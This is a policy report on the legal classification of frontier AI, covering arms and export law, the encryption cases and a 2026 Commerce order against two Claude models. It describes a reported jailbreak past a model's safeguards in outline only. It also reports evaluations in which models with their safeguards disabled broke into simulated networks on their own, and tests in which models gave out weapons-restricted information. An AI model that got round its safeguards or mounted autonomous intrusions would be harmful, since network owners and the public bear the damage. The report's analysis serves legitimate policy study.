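# Weapon, Utility or General-Purpose Technology: The Legal Consequences of Classifying AI

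## What a legal category does, and how AI is classified today

The legal classification of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which body of law governs an AI system, and so which officials have power over the company that made it. Ordinary products are classified too, and the result can differ between countries. American shops sell the sleep hormone melatonin as a food supplement, while British customers need a prescription because the law there treats it as a medicine.

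The dispute over how to classify AI is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models. Governments already have laws for weapons, for public utilities such as electricity companies, and for technologies that people use across the economy. Each body of law has its own agencies and remedies, and a developer (a company that trains frontier models) would have quite different duties depending on which one applied.

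### How a category attaches

In the US, AI is placed in a legal category in one of three ways: a legislature defines a term in a statute, an agency writes an entry on a control list, or an official makes a finding about one item or company. No US official has the job of permanently deciding what AI is.

Congress first wrote a definition of AI into law in 2018, in that year's defense authorization act. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, reprints the definition, which consists of five alternative descriptions broad enough to cover almost any program that learns from data. The definition gave the Pentagon a common vocabulary and a basis for its AI budget. It put no duty on any developer, since a definition binds nobody until another clause uses the term. The handbook traces nearly every legal definition of AI, enacted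 or proposed, to one of four earlier definitions. Drafters often copy the wording with little knowledge of the assumptions behind it.

Who interprets a statutory term also matters. US courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term if the statute makes the delegation clear, so Cavello and colleagues go a little far in concluding that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies. Where Congress has not delegated that power, a judge will decide whether a word written for blueprints and machine parts also covers a chatbot's answers.

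The Arms Export Control Act lets the president "designate those items which shall be considered as defense articles". These items make up the United States Munitions List, a control list run by the State Department. Exporters who are unsure whether a product is on the list can ask for an official ruling under the *Commodity jurisdiction* rule in federal regulations. The same rule requires the department to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before removing an item. Another agency may still regulate products that are not on the list. For most technology, that is the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

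Courts have sometimes refused to review a listing. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the owner of a computer disk challenged the State Department's designation of it as a defense article. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on reviewing agency decisions, because the arms statute ruled out judicial review of the designation. So a developer whose model went onto the Munitions List might get no ruling on that designation, even though developers who dispute the meaning of an ordinary statute may now get a fresh reading from a judge.

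In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule adding certain model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to the Commerce Department's control list of dual-use items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce rescinded the rule in May 2025, under President Trump. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) more cautiously describes a policy of not enforcing it.

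The government can act fastest by making a finding about a single company. Commerce can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a specified export, without first publishing a proposal or taking comments. It sent one to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Earlier that year, the government had also tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems and so loses some or all federal work. Findings can also serve voluntary programs. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" for a voluntary review before release.

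A letter to one developer is quick, but its competitors learn little from it about what is restricted. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a list entry with technical thresholds that all developers could read.

One model can fall under several of these rules at once. An article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information restricted by the arms rules and other information restricted by the dual-use rules, whatever the government decides about the model itself. State laws add further rules. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The press called all of them "AI legislation", though some concerned faked images and others biased decision software. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend that lawmakers start from the harm they want to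 prevent and the company or person best placed to prevent it. That is sound advice for drafting a new law, but an official facing an urgent problem has to use existing statutes and the categories they already contain.

### Metaphors and legal acts

People often compare AI to electricity or the atomic bomb, but these comparisons do not change anyone's legal duties. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a way around Fable 5's safeguards allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The letter to Anthropic nonetheless relied on the dual-use rules. Commerce does not run the Munitions List, and nobody had put the model on it.

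The slogan "AI is the new electricity" can support classifying AI as either a general-purpose technology or a utility. It may mean that AI, like electric power, will be used in every trade, which is a reason to regulate each use separately. It may equally mean that AI companies resemble power companies, which in much of the United States must serve every customer in their territory at prices a public commission approves.

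Comparisons still affect law, by influencing the people who make it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, reviewed 55 of them in *AI is Like…* and described five points at which they do their work:

- what inventors and investors choose to build;
- which academic fields study the effects;
- which problems reach the regulatory agenda;
- which remedies look natural once policymakers take up a problem;
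- how legislators and judges fit the technology into existing law.

The last of these has the most direct legal effect. Judges in common-law countries reason by analogy, so lawyers argue over which analogy fits. In copyright suits over image generators, the artists' lawyers called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their work. Others replied that it is closer to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. The companies are copying if the first description is right, but may not be if the second is. Labels can also act as a legal "sorter", as the review calls it, which is why social media firms have resisted being called "media companies".

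The review gives a reason not to overstate this effect. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. But a majority of the second group, though a smaller one, still preferred law and order. Persuading people to accept a term therefore does not guarantee that they will support the policy it suggests.

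A poor comparison does more lasting damage once it becomes part of a legal definition. The review calls this danger "governance misspecification", meaning that the legal term no longer matches what lawmakers cared about. Its examples include the US export thresholds of the 1990s for "high-performance computers", which did not account for how fast the technology was changing.

The nuclear comparison shows why a metaphor and a legal category need different tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of that literature object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That argument is persuasive for research,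 but it does little to help a company under a licence requirement, which must comply whether or not the category suits its product.

### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers of the leading US developers use the model without a copy, through hosted access. They send a question over the internet, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer comes back. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Users can run and alter these open-weight models on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

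Export law developed to govern the transfer of things, and model weights fit it reasonably well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has exported it to that person's country. If weights were on the control list, a developer might need a licence before letting a foreign engineer on its own staff handle them.

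Commerce published advisory opinions on remote access to cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown reads them as consistently holding that such access is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred, and Crowell & Moring (2026) describe the department's view in the same way. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law. In its June letter, Commerce acted as though it already had the power.

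Hosted and open-weight models also differ in practice. A provider can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did for every customer in the world within hours of the letter, but nobody can switch off weights that strangers have downloaded. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released capable open-weight models at about the time of the ban, and argued that an export control only works on something that "lives in one place". In July 2026, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported that Washington and Beijing had both signalled limits on open-weight models, with Beijing considering export restrictions of its own. Such limits could slow the next release, but they would come too late for models already in circulation.

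### Three categories and four points of comparison

In law, a weapon is an item that the state controls because of the harm an enemy or a criminal could do with it. The maker of a guided missile, for example, needs a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and much of what the maker knows about it is secret. Other national-security laws, such as the dual-use export rules and the Defense Production Act, can apply to things that are not weapons. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

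A public utility is a business that provides an essential service under public duties on access, price and reliability. An electricity company, for example, may not refuse to serve a household over the owner's politics, and it usually needs a regulator's approval to raise its rates. The category best suits hosted access to AI, because it depends on a company running the service continuously. Someone who downloads open weights has no continuing supplier for a regulator to place these duties on.

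General-purpose technology is an economist's term for a technology, such as the computer, that spreads through most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The United States has no general licence for computers, but medical regulators examine those in pacemakers and aviation regulators examine those in cockpits. On the view that AI is also a general-purpose technology, the law should regulate it according to its use. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar phrase, "general-purpose AI model", but as a legal category that places duties on the provider of the model itself.

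The choice among the three categories matters most on four disputed points. The first is developers' freedom to decide what to build, when to release it and which customers to refuse. The second is whether the law requires developers to test models for safety and fix the problems they find, or only controls who may have the models. The third is secrecy, because weapons law restricts the circulation of technical knowledge, some of which outside researchers need to check whether a model is safe. The fourth is international coordination, because allied governments and their companies want access to American models, and any common limit could hold only if rival governments accepted it.

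### Where the law stood in December 2026

In December 2026, US law had no single category for frontier models. The main federal instruments were Executive Order 14409 and the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. Commerce had ended the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). California had the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York had the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also counts Illinois among the states with laws on AI oversight. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were pending in Congress, and Pillsbury (2026) reported a bipartisan draft that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act classifies frontier models as general-purpose AI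 models.

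## The case for treating frontier AI as a weapon

Supporters of the weapon label argue that some frontier models can already function as weapons, or soon will. They expect foreign governments to steal or copy these models, and they think only the state's security agencies can guard them well enough.

### The strategic argument

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the current version of the argument. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He argues that a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and therefore puts AI in a category "more like nukes than the internet". He grants that AI has civilian uses, but replies that nuclear technology did too.

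Aschenbrenner's main worry is theft. A spy who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and he doubts that any private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring and physical defence of the data centres, some of which he thinks only a government can provide. He also objects to leaving such power with company executives. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he sees no reason to make an exception for what he expects to be the most powerful weapon of all.

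*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further on espionage, claiming that all the leading US developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. Outsiders have little means of checking this judgement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Its case rests on the view that AI gives attackers an advantage. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws in place for years because they cannot stop the machinery to fix them, and a vaccine takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. The paper concludes that governments should let a dual-use technology spread if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

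The two works differ on who should own the technology. Aschenbrenner expects a single national project to begin by 2027 or 2028, but he does not think the government must literally nationalise the developers. They might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The government would keep the military uses, and companies could later pursue civilian ones, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner admits that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one.

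Hendrycks and colleagues oppose concentrating US AI development in a single government project. They argue that satellites would easily spot it and that China would sabotage it rather than wait for the United States to dominate. They expect the great powers to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In the meantime, they assume that AI companies will keep operating as companies, and they would have governments license advanced chips, secure the weights of the most capable models and encourage the companies to block malicious use.

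Their plan needs less weapons law than the rhetoric suggests, because the licensing they describe would use the Commerce Department's existing dual-use controls. Aschenbrenner's plan much more closely resembles how a government buys and controls arms.

Both plans also depend on how quickly rivals can catch up without stealing anything. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capability by six to ten months. A later evaluation found a narrower gap, although the institute warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the most recent advances. If they do, guarding the weights gives a government a lead of only months. Aschenbrenner would say that those months are what matters, but that depends on his forecast of how fast superintelligence would change warfare.

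### What the models can do

The most direct public evidence appeared on December 1, 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The institute built it to test whether a model could find its own way through a network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review.

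OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

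Progress had been fast. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulation, which involved attacking a small, weakly defended network. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The Zero Energy test had three important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. A well-run company would also have staff trying to stop the intruder. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, because the success rate alone does not show how the model would have done without it.

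Switching off the safeguards for a test matters less to the argument about theft because, as Just Security notes, an adversary who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions. Officials would learn very little about that danger from a test with the safeguards on.

Other tests support the same conclusion but also show what the models still cannot do. In tests by the security firm Irregular on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that, unaided, can either produce working exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second ability. Before releasing Astra,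 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it has since given both Astra models that rating.

Models can also supply knowledge that helps people build conventional weapons. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, asked models from four leading US developers plain questions. Every model produced information that arms law would probably restrict, in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They built nothing from the answers, so they could not confirm that the information was correct.

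A company checking its own network needs much the same skill as an intruder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The evidence supports the claim that some models can do what a cyberweapon does, but whether they should count as weapons in law depends on a different test.

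### The law of arms

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act allows the president to control the import and export of "defense articles and defense services". The president has delegated this power to the secretary of state. Within the State Department, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which apply to everything on the U.S. Munitions List.

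Anyone in the business of making a listed item in the United States must register with the directorate. Under the regulations' *General Policies and Processes*, making a listed item once is enough to require registration, even if the manufacturer never exports. A developer that trained a single listed model would probably have to register.

The company then needs the directorate's approval before each export, unless an exemption applies, and again before a foreign buyer passes the item on. The department can suspend or revoke a licence without prior notice if it considers this "advisable". The company has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department explains its decision only as fully as security and foreign policy permit. The regulations also exclude these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer with customers in fifty countries could lose them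 all at once and have little basis for challenging the decision in court.

Another rule, which keeps a listed item under control after someone builds it into an unlisted product, would cause as much trouble for a general-purpose model. Software companies now build frontier models into accounting packages, search tools and customer-service systems. If a model were on the Munitions List, arms controls would still apply to it inside an accounting package, and the package would become difficult to sell abroad.

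The law covers defense services as well as hardware. These services include helping a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, to design, make, repair or use a defense article, giving foreign persons restricted technical data, and training foreign forces. If a model were a defense article, an engineer who helped a Canadian hospital set it up would be providing a defense service, and the employer would need approval or an exemption.

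This part of the law may already reach models that are not on the list. Suppose a foreign user asks a chatbot how to improve a missile's guidance system and gets a useful answer that nobody has published. An article in Just Security argues that the most defensible legal view treats the company that built and runs the model as the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so showing that the user had tricked the model would not automatically protect the company. That reading is plausible, but the State Department had issued no authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared.

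The State Department (2024) reviewed the definition to find activities by Americans that gave a critical military or intelligence advantage but were not covered by the existing rules, and it proposed new wording in July 2024. The regulations in force in June 2026 still used the old wording.

### Whether a general model could be listed

Most items are on the Munitions List because an entry describes them or because they are "specially designed" for use with another listed item. AI made for weapons easily meets these criteria. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives target identification and weapons guidance as examples, and advises that a model's weights may themselves be restricted if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system. The firm thinks the Commerce Department may instead have jurisdiction over dual-use tools, such as software for analysing satellite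 images.

Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra were not designed for any particular weapon, so the State Department could list them only by using its power to add new kinds of article. Under its *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the department must treat an item as a defense article if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". The item goes into Category XXI, a holding category, until the department writes a proper entry for it.

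That test does not require a military purpose. Under the policy, the intended use of an item after export is not, by itself, a factor, so a developer could not avoid listing just by showing that its customers are mostly civilians. The disk in the *Karn* case, which held encryption code, is a precedent for listing software with wide civilian uses. On the text alone, the department could list a frontier model.

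Keeping a frontier model on the U.S. Munitions List would be harder to justify than adding it. In a 2025 rule in the Federal Register, the State Department said that, firearms aside, it limits the list to items that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. The rule removed lead-free birdshot and equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming, and added large underwater drones with certain military features, according to *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR* (2025). Under the department's standard, a model should come off the list once foreign rivals offer one as good, which could be within a year. Officials must also consider what controls other countries impose, and this factor counts against listing as long as allied governments do not control comparable models.

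The rules on licences and built-in items are another reason for caution. A developer could hardly keep selling a listed model abroad as a mass-market product, so listing a model would in practice withdraw it from most foreign customers. The department has much better grounds for listing a version that a developer has trained for military work, and it could do so without listing the commercial model.

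### The objection to nuclear comparisons

Much of the case for classifying frontier AI as a weapon relies on a comparison with the history of nuclear weapons. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that this comparison has displaced others and is misdirecting American policy.

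Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on how a leader's decision leads to harm. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and millions could die within the hour. The head of an AI company also makes momentous decisions alone, but the harm from releasing a model comes later, when some of its many users use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

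That warning is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants to take superintelligence away from chief executives and put it under the military chain of command. The president heads that chain, and polling that Gibbons cites shows that the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons already makes most Americans uncomfortable. Aschenbrenner answers that the government has courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. His point about institutions is fair, but those checks work slowly and he expects the crucial decisions to come very fast.

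A better reply to Gibbons is that AI can be classified as a weapon without being compared to nuclear weapons. The Munitions List covers rifles and aircraft parts, and the legal test is military advantage. Her point about release slightly supports the weapon label, because a danger that arises from thousands of unknown users is a reason to control who gets the model. But it is a strong argument against copying nuclear institutions, which governments built to monitor a few facilities and a rare material rather than released models.

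In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco writes that inspectors could count and destroy chemical weapons, but AI is "not a single substance or weapon", and algorithms leave few physical traces. This is a serious obstacle to an international treaty, but less of one to a domestic licensing rule, which applies to a known company with a known product.

Others object that talk of weapons is dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essays, argues that they do more than describe what is coming, and that casting AI as a matter of national survival makes an arms race more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues share part of this fear, which is why they oppose a crash programme. But the objection concerns how officials and rivals will react to the word "weapon", so it is not evidence that the models are less capable than the tests suggest.

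### The objection to counting compute

Any weapons regime needs a way to tell which models it covers, and American policy has mostly relied on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials chose compute because they can count chips, and then came to treat the count as a measure of danger.

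Ukraine's forces use modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A dataset of Chinese origin is meant for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither the Ukrainian models nor a model trained on that dataset would come near a compute threshold. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models on chips that complied with US export limits.

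Gupta and Reddie also think the measure is politically weak. Nobody had defined the harm that the compute rules were meant to prevent, so the Trump administration did not have to show that the danger had passed when it dropped one set of them in 2025 as a burden on industry, or when it later approved sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend compute as the best single guide to what a model can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks, and compare chips to enriched uranium, which governments can track because it is physical and hard to make. The correlation is good evidence about general ability but weak evidence about a small model trained only to recognise warships, so critics of the measure are right about such narrow systems. Compute remains useful for deciding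 which general-purpose models to examine first.

Gupta and Reddie do not claim that frontier models are harmless. They propose to define weaponization by intent or by "objective immediate capability". Under the second test, a system that can produce exploits for unknown software flaws qualifies whatever its developer intended, and GPT-6.2 Astra might well meet that definition. Their criticism of the compute rules also applies less to arms law, because officials deciding whether to use Category XXI consider an item's function and performance. Arms law already covers small targeting models built for a listed weapon.

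If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, a rule based on performance would need constant updating. Gupta and Reddie therefore want regulators to use live benchmarks, which testers keep revising. The government would have to pay for the revisions for as long as the rule lasted.

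## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Claude models

The Commerce Department's dual-use rules are less strict than arms law. They leave most trade free and require a licence only for particular items, destinations, buyers or uses, which suits a product with mostly civilian customers. In June 2026 the department used these rules to cut off all foreign persons worldwide from two Claude models, an order of doubtful legality.

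### How dual-use control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the dual-use export rules. The Commerce Department carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the regulations and grants licences.

An exporter must first determine whether the regulations cover the item. They cover most goods, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it, but not most published information and software. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character classification number. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. The entry gives the reasons for control, which determine whether exports to a particular country need a licence. Some shipments that would otherwise need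 a licence qualify for an exception. Most consumer goods are not on the list and usually need no licence.

Part 744 of the regulations can override that result. Its end-use and end-user rules require a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is. A company can send an ordinary laptop to most countries without a licence, but it would need one if it knew the laptop was going to a missile programme in a country of concern.

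These rules mostly depend on what the exporter knows, and an is-informed letter removes any doubt about that knowledge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department keeps the letters private, and often follows them with a broader public rule.

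Under the deemed-export rule, a chip designer in Texas who shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the next office has exported it to India, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the rule because it worried about the effect on American business. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights could shut out some of the researchers an AI developer needs to fix a dangerous fault.

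### The encryption precedent

Encryption software is the closest precedent for a frontier model under export law. It has military value, but banks and ordinary internet users need it too. Until 1996 the State Department kept most encryption products on the Munitions List because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors that offered equally strong products.

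In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list through Executive Order 13026, but exporters still needed licences. The order justified the licensing requirement by what encryption software does rather than any information it might convey. That wording mattered because programmers had begun to argue in court that code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

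One of them was Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A district judge agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the judgment two to one. The majority objected that the rules let officials stop a scientist from publishing, with no firm standards, deadlines or prompt court review. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

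Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Commerce had just changed the export rules, so the court sent the case back to the district judge without deciding whether they were valid.

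These cases would give a developer only limited support. Both courts stressed that people read source code and learn from it, whereas nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the *Bernstein* panel objected largely to missing safeguards, which Congress or Commerce could add. The speech argument is stronger for a hosted model's answers, which are usually text that a person asked to read.

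The move to Commerce also made it easier to loosen the controls later. In January 2000 the department began allowing exports of most retail encryption products after a single technical review. Commerce could similarly loosen controls on a frontier model on its list once foreign competitors caught up.

### The model-weights entry

The AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to Commerce's export control list in January 2025 as entry 4E091. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI away from malicious users while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and excluded open-weight models.

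Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but Commerce announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on November 19, 2026. In its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau says that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

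When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, its regulations still contained an entry for model weights that it was choosing not to enforce. It could have enforced the entry and applied one published definition to every developer, but that would not have stopped customers from using Fable 5, because they never receive the weights.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

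At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign members of its own staff. Anthropic said Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that people sign up with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would have missed a foreign engineer in San Francisco. By midnight the company had switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

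Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Ten days later Lutnick sent a second one, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, and Anthropic needed no licence to provide the model to them, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

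The second letter still covered only exports, and in theory an American company not on the list could have used Mythos 5 all along. But Anthropic had no way to serve only Americans, so Commerce's list determined which American organisations regained access to the model.

Fable 5 had to wait until June 30, when Commerce ended the controls and Anthropic restored public access. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

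### The two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the result amounted to a working cyberweapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

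Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government knew about those flaws before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The R Street Institute describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and repair it. It quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

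The public evidence does not establish how serious the jailbreak was. Neither side has released the technical details, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's findings. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, it would have been reasonable to ask Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, as he describes. But almost any model on the market would have failed the same test if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said.

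Critics emphasize that Commerce took no action against GPT-5.5. This suggests that the government was not applying a consistent standard. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was in Fable 5, because the same jailbreak can do more harm in a more capable model, and Fable 5 was newer and more capable than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic was already in a hostile dispute with the Pentagon over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. A California judge later ruled for Anthropic (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but argues that officials needed a proper process even if their technical case was sound.

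The order was also hard to reconcile with government policy. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 to control every foreign person regardless of country. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

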